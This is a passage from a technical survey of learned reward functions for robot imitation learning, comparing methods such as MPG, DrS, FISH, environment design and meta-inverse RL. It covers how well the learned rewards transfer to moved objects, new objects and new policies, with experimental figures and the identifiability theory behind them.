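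DVD trains a classifier on the demonstrations alone to predict whether a behaviour belongs to the same task as a given demonstration. When Liu and Zhang froze this classifier and used it as a reward, the policy learned to score well without doing the task. Multi-task AIRL uses a similar classifier but keeps updating it against the robot's attempts. The best cloning method learned first from the other tasks' demonstrations and then also from the target task's.

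GAIL and multi-task AIRL practised across all the varied positions, but on average they did worse than a cloned policy that never practised, even though GAIL's policy had started from a cloned one. Practice may have helped GAIL at unlocking a door, where it reached 44%, compared with 29% for cloning. But GAIL reached only 18% at opening a drawer, compared with 31% for cloning, and 22% at locking a door, compared with 37%.

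Practising a wider variety of tasks didn't help either. PEMIRL, which learns to infer rewards by training on many tasks, was allowed to practise the other tasks as well, and it averaged 11%. Liu and Zhang attribute this to the limited training budget all the methods had, since PEMIRL needs many attempts.

More demonstrations made a bigger difference. With 200 demonstrations of the target task, GAIL, plain cloning and a simpler reward method called SQIL together averaged 70% over five tasks, while MPG reached 85%. SQIL was tested on an easier version in which only the object's position varied, so the 70% is somewhat inflated. But Liu and Zhang conclude that GAIL did poorly because it had few demonstrations of a task that varied a lot, and that the method itself is sound. Practising on varied instances did not by itself make up for having few demonstrations.

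The results for single tasks are much less certain than the averages. Each method had five training runs per task, with ten test attempts in each evaluation. GAIL succeeded at pulling a lever 52% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 45 percentage points. MPG succeeded at locking a door 58% of the time, plus or minus 32 points, and the best cloning method 52%, plus or minus 17, so there may be no real difference between them. Another method did slightly better than MPG in the maze. Still, MPG's average was higher than GAIL's in all nine tasks, usually by a wide margin.

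### How MPG made up for the missing demonstrations

MPG's reward has two parts, and the first is a classifier that learns from the other tasks. It takes a whole demonstration and one state and action, and estimates the probability that an expert at the demonstrated task would produce that state and action. In training, a demonstration paired with a state and action from the same task counts as a match, while states and actions from other tasks or from the robot's own attempts count as mismatches. With 200 demonstrations of each of the other tasks, the classifier has many examples of how expert behaviour changes when the objects move.

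The second part estimates how far the robot is from anything a demonstrator did. A function p(s) assigns 0 to every demonstrated state s, and training pushes its value up everywhere else. Whenever the robot moves from one state to the next, however, training also enforces the limit

p(s_t) ≤ p(s_{t+1}) + 0.001

If the robot once got from some state to a demonstrated one in 50 steps, p can be at most 0.05 there. If it later finds a route that takes 30 steps, the limit drops to 0.03. So p settles near the length of the shortest route found so far, in thousandths. The full reward for a step is

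r = d + 100 × (p(s_t) − p(s_{t+1}))

where d is the classifier's output. Moving one step closer to the demonstrated states earns 0.1, and moving one step away costs 0.1. This gives the robot some guidance in places where the classifier's output is flat.

MPG also makes limited use of unlabelled successes. When the classifier's confidence that the robot is behaving like an expert reaches 80% or 90%, depending on the task, MPG adds that state to the demonstrated ones when training p. The robot's better attempts can therefore supplement the few demonstrations, although the classifier still trains on every attempt as a mismatch.

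The two parts worked better together than either did alone. When Liu and Zhang removed the other tasks' demonstrations, the full method did only about as well as the distance part alone in most of the environments they tested. The classifier's contribution therefore came mainly from those demonstrations. In block stacking, increasing the other tasks from two to four helped, but increasing them to eight added little.

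The 81.2% figure covers only the policies trained alongside the reward. Liu and Zhang list as a limitation that their reward "cannot be reused to train a new policy from scratch", because it was learned together with the policy. With MPG, a robot can learn to handle varied instances of a task from a few demonstrations, but the learned reward doesn't transfer to new policies.

### Varied practice with a reward that never changes

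Varied practice can work with a fixed reward, which suggests that its benefit may not depend on improving the reward. In *Teach a Robot to FISH*, Haldar, Pari and colleagues (2023) got good results with a fixed reward on three real robots and nine tasks, including opening a door, flipping a bagel and picking up a dollar bill. Each task had one to three demonstrations, lasting about a minute in total, and the robot then practised for at most 20 minutes. The position of the object or the robot changed at the start of each attempt.

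The reward measures how closely the images from an attempt match those from a demonstration. The researchers train a network on the demonstrations by behaviour cloning, then freeze it and use it to turn each image into a short list of numbers. A technique called optimal transport pairs the attempt's images with the demonstration's so that the total difference between their numbers is as small as possible. A smaller total gives a higher reward. The reward function uses no success labels and stays fixed as the robot practises.

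The robots succeeded in 93% of test attempts on average, with five or ten attempts per task. An adversarial method given the same demonstrations and practice limit failed every attempt in eight of the nine tasks and succeeded in 40% of attempts in the other.

The reward was only part of the reason. ROT, an earlier method, also used optimal transport for its reward but averaged just 24%. ROT adjusted the whole cloned policy during practice, while Haldar and colleagues took a simple policy from the demonstrations, kept it fixed, and learned only corrections to its actions. They also limited which movements the robot could correct, such as only vertical motion for the bagel. These choices made the search much easier but required a person to know in advance which corrections would matter.

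The same kind of reward also worked for some new objects. The researchers gave one demonstration with one object and then let the robot practise with others for five minutes. Success fell as the objects became less like the original. The arm could not flip a flatbread, which is much softer than a bagel and needs a different motion, and the hand could not pick up a wallet. Rewarding the robot for matching the demonstration is useful only when success with the new object still looks roughly the same.

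### Rewards learned on some objects and reused on others

The largest test of reuse comes from *DrS*, which learned rewards while a robot practised with all the objects in a set of simulated objects. It then froze the rewards and used them to train policies from scratch on a second set.

| Task | Objects used to learn the reward | New objects | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up an object and moving it to a goal | 74 | about 1,600 | 100 |
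| Turning on a faucet | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| Opening a cabinet door | 4 | 6 | 200 |

For the first task, that is little more than one demonstration per object. Even so, policies trained with the frozen rewards succeeded on the new objects in all three tasks. For moving objects and turning faucets, the frozen rewards worked about as well as rewards the simulation's designers wrote by hand.

*DrS* trains its classifiers to distinguish successes from failures, rather than demonstrations from the policy's attempts. Any success counts as a positive example, whether it comes from a demonstration or the policy, and the method keeps old failures as negative examples. The classifiers can therefore keep learning after the policy has become good.

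The method also divides each task into stages. For moving an object, the simulation signals when the gripper has grasped it, when it is within 2.5 centimetres of the goal, and when everything has come to rest. Each stage has its own classifier, which separates attempts that got beyond that stage from attempts that did not. The reward for reaching a state s is

R(s) = k + ⅓ tanh(D_k(s))

where k is the current stage and D_k is the output of its classifier. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, a robot that hasn't grasped the object gets between −0.33 and 0.33, and one that has grasped it gets between 0.67 and 1.33. Reaching a later stage always pays more than doing well in an earlier one, and the classifier guides the robot within each stage.

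The simulation still supplies k when the robot trains on new objects, so only the reward's classifiers are frozen, and the robot keeps getting correct information about its progress. The classifiers were still essential, because policies trained on k alone had limited success.

### Good practice results with rewards that could not be reused

*DrS* also tested two reduced versions of the method on the object-moving task. One learned an ordinary GAIL reward. When the researchers reused this reward, they combined it with the stage signals and tried several weightings. The other version still compared successes with failures but used a single classifier for the whole task instead of dividing it into stages.

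By the end of reward learning, both versions succeeded about as often as the full method on the 74 practice objects, but training with either version's reward didn't produce a successful policy on the new objects. All three rewards came from practice with the same 74 objects, so the variety of objects can't explain why only the full method's reward transferred.

The two failures probably have different causes. The GAIL reward may have failed because its classifier's output collapsed towards 1/2. The version without stages had success labels, which should have prevented this collapse. It more likely failed because a single classifier had to guide the policy through a long task, most of which lies far from success. With the three stages merged into two, new policies could still learn from the reward, but more slowly, which supports this explanation.

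Another method in the comparison, VICE-RAQ, could get unlimited success labels from the simulation, but it failed even on the practice objects. It trained a classifier to separate successful final states from all others. The classifier scored nearly everything the robot did early in training equally low, so the unlimited labels helped little.

ORIL, the method of Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, failed in a third way. Its reward had worked fairly well when the policy, like the reward, learned only from recordings. In the *DrS* tests, where a new policy could explore for itself, ORIL's reward produced no successes in any of the three tasks. *DrS* concludes that the reward had overfitted to the recordings and that the policy exploited its errors. A policy confined to recorded data has much less opportunity to find such errors, so the earlier result is weak evidence that the reward would work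 for a robot that practises.

The policy trained alongside a good reward could also be reused. When the researchers transferred it to the new objects and trained it further on the frozen reward, it did slightly better than with the hand-written reward. However, Szot and colleagues had seen AIRL's old policy nearly stop succeeding after such training.

### Frozen and updated rewards on real robots

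If a reward does transfer, updating it on every new instance may be unnecessary. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* used a real robot arm to compare updating a reward between rounds of practice with training it only once. In one task, the arm picked a carrot off a moving conveyor belt and put it on a plate. In the other, it placed a shuttlecock on top of another. The starting policies were trained on 20 and 60 demonstrations, and the reward was trained on labelled attempts.

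For the updated version, the starting policy made 50 attempts, which the researchers used to train the reward and then improve the policy. The improved policy made 50 more, and the researchers updated the reward and the policy again. For the fixed version, they pooled the same 100 attempts, trained the reward on them once and then trained the policy. The shifted tests changed the position, angle or colour of the objects.

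| Test | Starting policy | Reward trained once | Updated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrot, all attempts | 32 of 50 | 36 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
| Carrot, shifted only | 8 of 25 | 12 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Shuttlecock, all attempts | 30 of 50 | 39 of 50 | 43 of 50 |
| Shuttlecock, shifted only | 9 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

The robot with the updated reward did better in both tasks, succeeding in 85 of 100 attempts overall against 75 of 100 for the other robot, but chance could produce a difference this large. Four of its six extra successes with the carrot came when the carrot lay near the limit of the arm's reach, where it succeeded in all five attempts and the other robot in only one. When the carrot was only rotated, it succeeded in 12 of 20 attempts and the other robot in 11.

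The comparison also tests something narrower than the 2016 hypothesis. Both rewards had trained on the same 100 attempts, so neither had more information about how the task varies. The difference was whether the reward and the policy improved in two rounds or in one. A gain from this difference could come from better guidance at each point in training, as in the steering explanation, even if the final reward were no better. The researchers did not train a new policy on either finished reward.

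In one test by Haldar and colleagues, keeping the reward fixed worked much better. When they let the image-encoding network change during practice, which also changed the reward, success at picking up the dollar bill fell from eight attempts in ten to none, while bagel flipping stayed at nine in ten. The policy uses the same network, so the changing reward may not be the only cause of the drop. This result is compatible with the carrot robot's, because that robot's updates drew on labels showing which attempts had worked, whereas the changes to the image network used no such labels.

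A reward can also transfer without being updated. *Beyond Pixels* learned a reward from five demonstrations of a real arm opening a box, froze it, and used it to train the robot for 30 minutes on each of five variants. In 20 attempts per variant, the robot succeeded 20 times with the box moved about 5 centimetres and 19 times with it moved about 10. It succeeded 18 and 17 times with two boxes of different colours, textures and sizes, and 15 times with the camera turned nearly 45 degrees. With a rival reward that was also trained on a large collection of robot data, the robot succeeded 10 times for the smaller move and at most twice on each of the other four variants.

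This reward used a success signal from a separate classifier as well as the demonstrations. The researchers had also built it to track the objects' positions relative to each other, so it didn't have to learn through practice that the box's absolute position was irrelevant. They tested only one task this way and did not compare the frozen reward with an updated version.

### The studies side by side

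None of these studies varies the number of practice instances while keeping the attempts, demonstrations and labels constant, and then trains new policies on each finished reward. That experiment would show how much the variety of instances helps a reward transfer. *DrS* comes closest, but its three tasks differ in too many ways for a comparison of 4 doors with 74 household objects to mean much. The table shows other differences between the studies. Its demonstration column counts only demonstrations of the task itself.

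| Study | New instances | Success labels | Demonstrations | Reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyer and colleagues, GAIL | Random layouts, no practice there | No | 10, in one layout | Updated in the old layout only | Score fell from 0.72 to 0.22 |
| Liu and Zhang, GAIL | Varied positions, with practice | No | 2–25 | Updated | 35.9% success |
| Liu and Zhang, MPG | Varied positions, with practice | No | 2–25 | Updated | 81.2% success, but the reward cannot train a new policy |
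| Haldar and colleagues | Varied positions, with practice | No | 1–3 | Fixed from the start | 93% success |
| *DrS* | New objects, with practice after the reward was frozen | Yes, plus stage signals | 100–200, none with the new objects | Frozen | New policies succeeded in all three tasks |
| *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* | Shifted positions, angles and colours | Yes | 20 or 60 | Updated, or trained once | 85 or 75 successes in 100 |
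| *Beyond Pixels* | Moved box, new boxes, new camera angle, with practice | Yes, from a classifier | 5, used to learn the reward | Frozen | 15 to 20 successes in 20 |

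## How much do demonstrations of the new instances add?

A demonstration at a new cup position shows the robot what a good pour looks like there, which its own unlabelled attempts can't do. In the hand example, a single demonstration with the target at 14 corrected the cost function. But a person has to give each demonstration, and a robot that needs one for every cup position doesn't save that person much work. So it matters how many new instances, and which ones, someone has to demonstrate before the robot can handle the rest.

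### Demonstrations only after mistakes

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learner that meets one task after another and gets a demonstration only when it does badly. The human's reward is a sum θ + R. The learner knows R, which is specific to the task, but not θ, which is the same in every task. In their example of a self-driving car, R rewards the car for parking, and θ covers general courtesy, such as not boxing in the neighbouring cars. R can also be zero throughout, which gives the ordinary case of one unknown reward and many instances. Each task has three steps:

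1. The learner proposes a policy.
2. The human judges how far its value under θ + R falls short of the best possible.
3. If the shortfall is at most ε, nothing happens. Otherwise the learner has made a mistake, and the human demonstrates the best policy.

Suppose the hand's cost function has all its weight on position 10, and the person accepts a miss of up to one unit. Targets between 9 and 11 never lead to a demonstration, but one would have added little there. If the target is at 14, the hand misses by four units and the person gives a demonstration, which is much more informative than one for a target near 10.

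The number of demonstrations needed to learn θ depends heavily on who picks the tasks. A learner that can design them freely can find θ by binary search. In every state, the human can either stay or move to a reference state with zero reward. The human stays if θ + R is positive in that state and leaves if it is negative. The learner adjusts R after each demonstration so that the next one halves the range of possible values again. If θ lies between −1 and 1 in every state, seven demonstrations determine it to within 0.01, however many states there are. This is a very generous definition of a demonstration, because each one reveals what the human would do from every starting state.

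Amin and colleagues also considered an adversary who picks the tasks to cause as many mistakes as possible. If θ consists of d unknown numbers between −1 and 1, their algorithm makes at most

2d(d + 1) log(4√d / ε)

mistakes. With a tolerance of 0.1, that is 101 mistakes for three unknown numbers and 1,064 for ten. No algorithm can avoid a number of mistakes that grows at least in proportion to d log(1/ε), because the adversary can ask about one unknown number at a time and set R so that the learner has to guess.

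The proof uses an ellipsoid that contains every θ still possible. The learner always acts as if the centre of the ellipsoid, c, were the truth. Let x describe the learner's behaviour by how much time it spends in each state, and let x\* describe the human's. The learner chose x because it looked at least as good as x\* under c, so (c + R)·(x\* − x) ≤ 0. If this was a mistake, then (θ + R)·(x\* − x) > ε. Subtracting one from the other removes R:

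(θ − c)·(x\* − x) > ε

So θ must lie on one side of a plane through the centre. The learner discards the other half and fits a new ellipsoid around what remains. Each mistake shrinks the volume by a factor of at least e^(1/(2(d+1))), or about 12% for three unknowns. No cut removes values within ε/2 of the true θ, so the volume can't fall below a fixed minimum, which limits the number of mistakes.

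The bound limits the number of mistakes but not when they happen. If the cup stays in the same place for a year, the robot may pour perfectly until someone moves it, and then fail. The learner may also never identify θ, since an adversary who keeps repeating one task reveals nothing new. In that case the learner doesn't need θ, because it can keep copying the demonstration.

People demonstrate single trajectories rather than complete policies. In this case, the human starts the demonstration from the state where the learner went wrong, because a demonstration from the beginning might never reach that state. The learner also has to average over a batch of mistakes before each cut, which increases the bound by a factor of order 1/ε².

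### Asking where the current reward would do worst

Waiting for mistakes is a bad way to learn if mistakes break plates. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose where to see the next demonstration. It has a set of possible environments, such as a maze with its walls in different places, and a belief about the reward, which is a probability distribution over candidate reward functions. In each round it picks the environment

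arg max over T of [ min over π of E_R ( V\*(R, T) − V(π, R, T) ) ]

Here V(π, R, T) is the value of policy π in environment T if R is the true reward, and V\*(R, T) is the best value that any policy could achieve there. Their difference is the regret, and E_R averages it over the learner's belief about R. For each environment, the learner finds the policy with the lowest average regret. It then asks for a demonstration in the environment where this lowest average regret is highest, updates its belief, and repeats.

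For the hand, suppose the learner assigns equal probability to the demonstrator caring only about the target and caring only about position 10. With the target at 10 + d, the best compromise is to stop halfway between position 10 and the target, which gives an average regret of d²/4. This regret is 0 with the target at 10, 0.25 at 11 and 4 at 14, so the learner requests a demonstration with the target at 14.

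Regret is more useful here than uncertainty alone, because some uncertainty never affects behaviour. If the reward is uncertain only in a corner of the maze that no sensible policy would enter, the regret is zero and no one has to demonstrate anything there.

The paper's Lemma 4.1 gives a condition for stopping. If the largest of these minimum regrets is zero, a policy trained on the average of the candidate rewards is optimal in every environment in the set. Regret can't be negative, so if its average is zero, it is zero for every candidate reward. Because a policy's value is linear in the reward, the policy with the lowest average regret is the best one for the average reward. The lemma only helps if the true reward is still among the candidates, and it doesn't cover environments outside the set.

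This made a difference in a simulated maze with three goal squares worth 1 each and strips of lava worth −1. The learner saw two demonstrations in each of three rounds. When the maze stayed fixed, the demonstrator always went to the nearest goal, so more demonstrations would not have revealed the other two. Placing obstacles at random also failed to reveal all three goals, and some of the random mazes had no way through. When the learner chose the mazes, it found all three goals and all the lava. In a second layout, it again found all the goals but only some of the lava, while the other two approaches found one goal each.

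### Chosen, random and fixed environments

For larger problems, Kleine Buening and colleagues combined the idea with AIRL. They trained one shared reward with a separate classifier and policy for each environment. Each classifier compares demonstrations only with attempts from the same environment, so a demonstration in one environment does not count against a good attempt in another. That could happen when guided cost learning used a single Z. AIRL gives no probability distribution over rewards, so they used the rewards learned separately in each environment as a rough substitute.

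They tested this on a continuous maze and on three simulated robots whose bodies and gravity varied. They trained every method on 50 demonstrations. For the multi-environment methods, these came from five environments, or ten for the maze, while for ordinary AIRL and behaviour cloning all 50 came from one. The researchers then froze each learned reward and used it to train new policies in ten environments without demonstrations, so this is a proper test of relearning. In the table, 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 that of an expert.

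| Task | AIRL, chosen environments | AIRL, random environments | AIRL, one environment | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 | 22 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 | −6 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 | −14 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 | 130 |

Averaged over the four tasks, the score rose from about 37 with one environment to 51 with several random ones and 57 with carefully chosen ones, so most of the gain came from variety. The standard errors are as large as 13 points, and none of the differences between chosen and random environments can be distinguished from chance on these tests. The evidence that several environments are better than one is stronger, especially for the maze and Hopper.

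Adding demonstrations from the same environment didn't make up for a lack of variety. As demonstrations increased in the continuous maze, AIRL with one environment hardly improved, while the version that kept choosing new environments improved until it had about 25. In Swimmer, however, the cloned policy worked under every change and did far better than any learned reward, so there was little reason to learn a reward.

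Villin and colleagues looked more closely at when choosing the settings for demonstrations helps. Their learner first collects demonstrations from each available setting in turn, then from whichever setting would add most to what it has already learned about the reward. They prove that, after this first phase, the number of available settings doesn't affect how fast the worst shortfall shrinks. In small random problems with ten settings to choose from, they gave every method 100 demonstrations and measured the worst shortfall across 1,000 unseen settings.

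| How the method picked settings | Settings all about equally different | Settings unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| One setting only | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Each in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Environment design | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Most informative, with no initial rotation | 2.9 | 12.6 |

When the settings were about equally different, demonstrating them in turn worked nearly as well as choosing which to demonstrate. Choosing mattered when many settings repeated each other and a few were unusual. In a set of 100 random mazes, 20 demonstrations in chosen mazes worked as well as 100 given in turn.

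Many of the mazes the method chose were impossible to solve. Kleine Buening and colleagues had dismissed such mazes as uninformative, but Villin and colleagues assume a demonstrator who follows the maximum entropy model. Such a demonstrator wanders evenly when no goal is reachable, which shows that the reachable squares are all worth the same. A person in an impossible maze would more likely give up or complain. A method that picks demonstrations by their information content can waste demonstrations if its model of the demonstrator is wrong.

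### When two environments are enough

Even perfect knowledge of the demonstrator's policy in one environment leaves the reward ambiguous. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show how much ambiguity remains for a demonstrator who maximises reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour. In a world with 100 states and four actions, a reward consists of 400 numbers. The policy fixes 300 of them, because its four probabilities in each state must add up to one. That leaves 100 free numbers, one for each state, which are the bonuses of potential-based shaping.

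Choosing better demonstrations in the same environment can't remove this freedom. This limits methods such as the one in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which chooses trajectories to request within a fixed environment. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of assumptions about the demonstrator, the learned reward may lead to different policies than the true reward once the dynamics change.

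A second environment can remove the ambiguity, because the shaping bonuses stop cancelling when the dynamics change. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments with sufficiently different dynamics identify the reward up to a constant, which never affects behaviour. Two demonstrators with different discount factors can also be enough, but it is hard to see how one would ask a person to pour almonds with a different discount factor.

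*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for whether two environments are "sufficiently different". The test uses a matrix built from the two environments' dynamics and discount factors, with two columns for every state. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank of the matrix is one less than the number of columns. The environments don't have to be very different. In a grid with 100 cells, the condition was met when the agent slipped to a random neighbouring cell 40% of the time in one environment and 20% in the other.

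That result assumes the learner knows both policies perfectly, so it can mislead when the learner has only a finite number of demonstrations. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with one good state and one bad state. In both demonstration environments, the agent's actions barely affect where it goes, so the demonstrator acts almost at random. The rank condition holds, but a reward with the opposite sign fits the behaviour nearly as well as the true one. In a third environment where actions matter, an agent trained on that reward goes to the bad state.

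They therefore measure the difference between environments by an angle between the sets of reward changes that are undetectable in each one. When the angle is small, halving it quadruples their bound on the transfer error. In their grid-world tests, rewards transferred better when the angle was larger, but those tests used between 1,000 and a million demonstrations.

### Moved cups and new objects

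Most of these results concern changes in dynamics, not moved cups, and all of the experiments are simulations.

If the cup's position is part of the state and the robot never touches the cup, the position stays the same whatever the robot does. Rolland and colleagues prove that when part of the state evolves independently of everything else, including the agent's actions, no number of demonstrators can identify the reward. For the cup, the remaining ambiguity includes a separate bonus for each position, like the charge b in the hand example. These bonuses do no harm as long as the cup stays still, but if the robot could push the cup, a policy trained on the reward might move the cup to the position with the highest bonus.

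A reward can therefore be good enough for a new environment without being identified. Rolland and colleagues give an exact condition: the known environments are enough if a demonstrator in the new one would not narrow the possible rewards any further. In a simulated grid with changing wind, demonstrators in four environments were enough to train an optimal policy under a new distribution of winds, although the reward was still not identifiable.

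These identification results also assume that the learner knows what the demonstrator would do in every state. If the state includes the cup's position, the learner already knows what the demonstrator would do for every position and has none left to generalise to. Learning from a few positions requires a reward whose features carry over to others, as the hand's two distances do. The results of Villin and colleagues are the most relevant to pouring because they allow for such features and for moved targets. They suggest demonstrating positions where the rewards that still fit the earlier demonstrations would lead to different behaviour.

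The theorems apply less directly to new objects, because they compare environments with the same states and actions. They can still cover a taller cup if height is one of the reward function's inputs. A clear glass seen through a camera may produce inputs unlike any in the earlier demonstrations, and the reward function must then be trained to recognise the glass as well as which actions with it to reward. Demonstrations with the glass could help with both, but none of these bounds gives the number needed.

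### The cost in human time

The argument for choosing demonstrations carefully assumes that they are hard to collect, but none of these experiments measured how hard. The demonstrators were computed or trained policies, which could repeat a task as often as the researchers liked.

For the pouring robot, a rough estimate favours demonstrations. Joint training took 75 attempts at one test position and 130 at the other, and someone had to put the almonds back after each attempt. If that takes ten seconds, the person spends about 13 minutes resetting at the first position and 22 at the second. A demonstration takes five seconds plus the same ten seconds to reset, so in that time the person could have given 50 demonstrations at the first position and more than 80 at the second, compared with the thirty that Finn and colleagues collected in total.

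The robot would still have to practise after seeing a demonstration, so demonstrating wouldn't save all of that time. But one or two demonstrations at the new position would add less than a minute, and they would give the cost function an example of success where it had none. Finn and colleagues didn't try this. The trade-off changes if the robot practises in simulation or can reset the task itself, or if only a skilled operator can demonstrate the task.

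On a physical robot, choosing the positions by computer could take more work than it saves. Environment design needs policies trained under each candidate reward in each candidate environment. Comparing five environments with four candidate rewards can require 25 policies, because the current best estimate of the reward also needs one in each environment. At 75 attempts per policy, the robot would make 1,875 pours to choose where to ask for the next demonstration. Without a good simulator, it takes less work for the person to spread the cup positions widely and add a demonstration wherever the robot spills.

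That last rule is close to the protocol of Amin and colleagues, and it also requires someone to check every attempt, including the good ones. Almonds on the table are easy to notice, but a car that parks neatly while boxing in its neighbour is harder to catch. If the human misses the mistake, the learner gets no demonstration.

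## Can a better-built reward do without retraining?

Demonstrations at several cup positions help because they rule out rewards that fit only some of those positions. A designer can also rule out rewards before any demonstration by limiting what the robot can learn. In the dish-rack task, for example, the cost function received only positions relative to the slot. If a restriction excludes most of the wrong rewards and keeps the right one, a few demonstrations may be enough, and the robot can keep the same reward when the task changes.

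### Two penalties on the shape of the cost

The usual way to keep a neural network simple is to penalise large parameters. Finn and colleagues considered this often insufficient for a cost function, because two parameters of the same size can affect the cost very differently. They penalised the way the cost changes over time instead. Their first penalty is

g₁(τ) = Σ [ (c(x_{t+1}) − c(x_t)) − (c(x_t) − c(x_{t−1})) ]²

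where x_t is the state at step t. The outer bracket is the change in the cost's slope from one step to the next, so a cost that falls at a constant rate has no penalty. This penalty applies to the demonstrations and to the robot's own attempts, and it assumes that progress in the task is gradual. The second applies only to the demonstrations:

g₂(τ) = Σ [ max(0, c(x_t) − c(x_{t−1}) − 1) ]²

Finn and colleagues wanted the cost to fall at every step of a demonstration, because they assumed the demonstrator keeps getting closer to the goal. But the printed formula penalises only rises of more than 1. Replacing its −1 with +1 would penalise every step on which the cost fails to fall by at least 1, which fits their description better.

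Suppose the hand moves from 4 to the target at 14 in ten equal steps. The flat cost, which is 5 everywhere except at the target, has a first penalty of 25 because it drops at the end, while a cost equal to the distance from the target has a first penalty of zero. The second penalty as printed is zero for both costs, but with the sign changed it is 9 for the flat cost and still zero for the distance. So the penalties can favour a cost that guides the robot from far away, which the maximum entropy loss did little to encourage.

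If the target is at position 10 in every demonstration, the demonstrations can't show whether the hand's reward should depend on the target or on position 10, because the two terms and their penalties are equal at every step.

The researchers tested the penalties by removing one at a time in two simulated tasks, reaching with an arm and inserting a peg. They ran each task with the policy started from random motion and from the demonstrations, for four settings in total, and averaged four runs on four initial conditions. The first penalty improved the results significantly in all four settings, and without it the arm failed to insert the peg. The second helped in three of the four. These results come from joint training, so they don't show that either penalty produced a cost function that could train a new policy.

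Finn and colleagues used both penalties in their pouring experiment, but new policies trained on the learned cost still got only 34% of the almonds into the cup.

### A starting point learned from other tasks

A person who sees someone pour into one cup assumes that the cup matters more than the spot on the table, having watched a great many other people pour things. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to give a learner the same kind of experience. Their method first trains on demonstrations of many related tasks and looks for good starting parameters θ for the reward network. For each task it takes a step of size α on a few of the demonstrations:

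φ = θ − α ∇L_train(θ)

It then measures how well the adjusted parameters φ fit other demonstrations of the same task, and changes θ to improve this fit across all tasks. Both the adjustment and the measurement use the maximum entropy loss. On a new task, the learner starts from θ and takes a few of the same adjustment steps on the demonstrations it has.

In the hand example, demonstrations with the target at 10 don't change the weights, however many steps the learner takes. If other tasks have taught the learner to start with all the weight on the target, it gets the new task right. Experience with those tasks doesn't help if their targets never moved either.

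Xu and colleagues tested the method in two simulated settings. In the first, an agent saw an image of a landscape from above and had to reach one object while avoiding two others and keeping to its preferred terrain. The learner got demonstrations with the objects in one arrangement. The researchers then rearranged the objects and computed the best policy for the learned reward. With fewer than ten demonstrations, the new method did well while the alternatives overfitted. With 20 or more, learning the reward from scratch did as well as the new method.

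In the second setting, an agent with a first-person view moved through simulated houses. The researchers used 1,004 tasks for the initial training and tested on others, with five demonstrations of each. The table gives the success rate of the best policy for each learned reward, except for behaviour cloning, which learns no reward.

| Method | Fetch and carry, familiar houses | Navigate, familiar houses | Fetch and carry, new houses | Navigate, new houses |
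|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.4% | 8.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |
| Reward started from the average over tasks | 37.3% | 83.7% | 38.3% | 89.7% |
| Reward learned from scratch | 42.4% | 87.9% | 48.1% | 89.9% |
| Reward started from learned θ | 52.3% | 90.7% | 56.3% | 91.0% |

(The paper also prints overall rates of 77.3% and 82.6% for the last row. The mix of tasks that reproduces the other rows' overall rates would give about 72% and 80%.)

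The gain is about ten percentage points on the harder kind of task and small on the easier one. The parameters in the second row also came from all 1,004 tasks, but they were trained to produce one reward that did reasonably well on all of them, and they were a worse starting point than random parameters. Training on related tasks helped only when it prepared the network to adapt.

A robot with thirty demonstrations of pouring has no such collection of tasks, and anyone assembling one has to include the right kinds of variation. The method also computes the best policy exactly at each step of learning, which requires a known model of the dynamics. Xu and colleagues leave unknown dynamics to future work, so their method couldn't have run on the pouring robot.

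### Averaging over every reward that fits

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, consider a learner with no related tasks, helpful features or further demonstrations. Many rewards fit the demonstrations it has, but they lead to different behaviour in a new environment. Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing the policy with the smallest average shortfall across these rewards. As in environment design, this is the best policy for the average reward.

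It is hard to decide what to average over, because the set of rewards that fit the demonstrations is infinitely large. Lazzati and Metelli prove that limiting every reward to between −1 and 1 can favour some policies over others, because more of the rewards in that range make those policies optimal. They instead limit the values that the rewards imply, in a way that gives each policy the demonstrator might have an equal share of the rewards.

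Averaging over everything the learner doesn't know then leads back to copying the demonstrator. If the demonstrator always acts optimally, the average is 1 for the demonstrated action in each visited state and 0 for the other actions there. If the demonstrator follows the maximum entropy model, the average is the logarithm of the probability of each action. This is the log-probability reward again, which only restates the demonstrator's policy.

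Lazzati and Metelli confirmed this in simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, where they reversed the arrow actions so that "left" moved the agent right. Policies trained on the average reward tended to repeat the demonstrated actions, which now moved the agent in the opposite direction. This would be a mistake if the demonstrator had been heading for a particular cell. In the original environment, however, the best policy for the average reward is also optimal for the true reward.

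In the hand example, averaging over all the ways to split the weight gives an equal split, so the hand stops at 12 when the target is at 14. This halves the largest possible error, but the hand misses every target except the one at 10. Averaging is a hedge, though it may be the best one can do without more information.

The method needs few demonstrations where it applies. If an optimal demonstrator visits 100 states, and each appears in at least a tenth of the trajectories, 76 trajectories are enough to recover the average exactly with 95% confidence. But the theory covers only finite sets of states and actions, and each trajectory must have at least as many steps as there are states.

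### Five demonstrations and a written program

FLORA, the method in *Beyond Pixels*, puts the restriction in two places: what the reward can depend on, and what form it can take.

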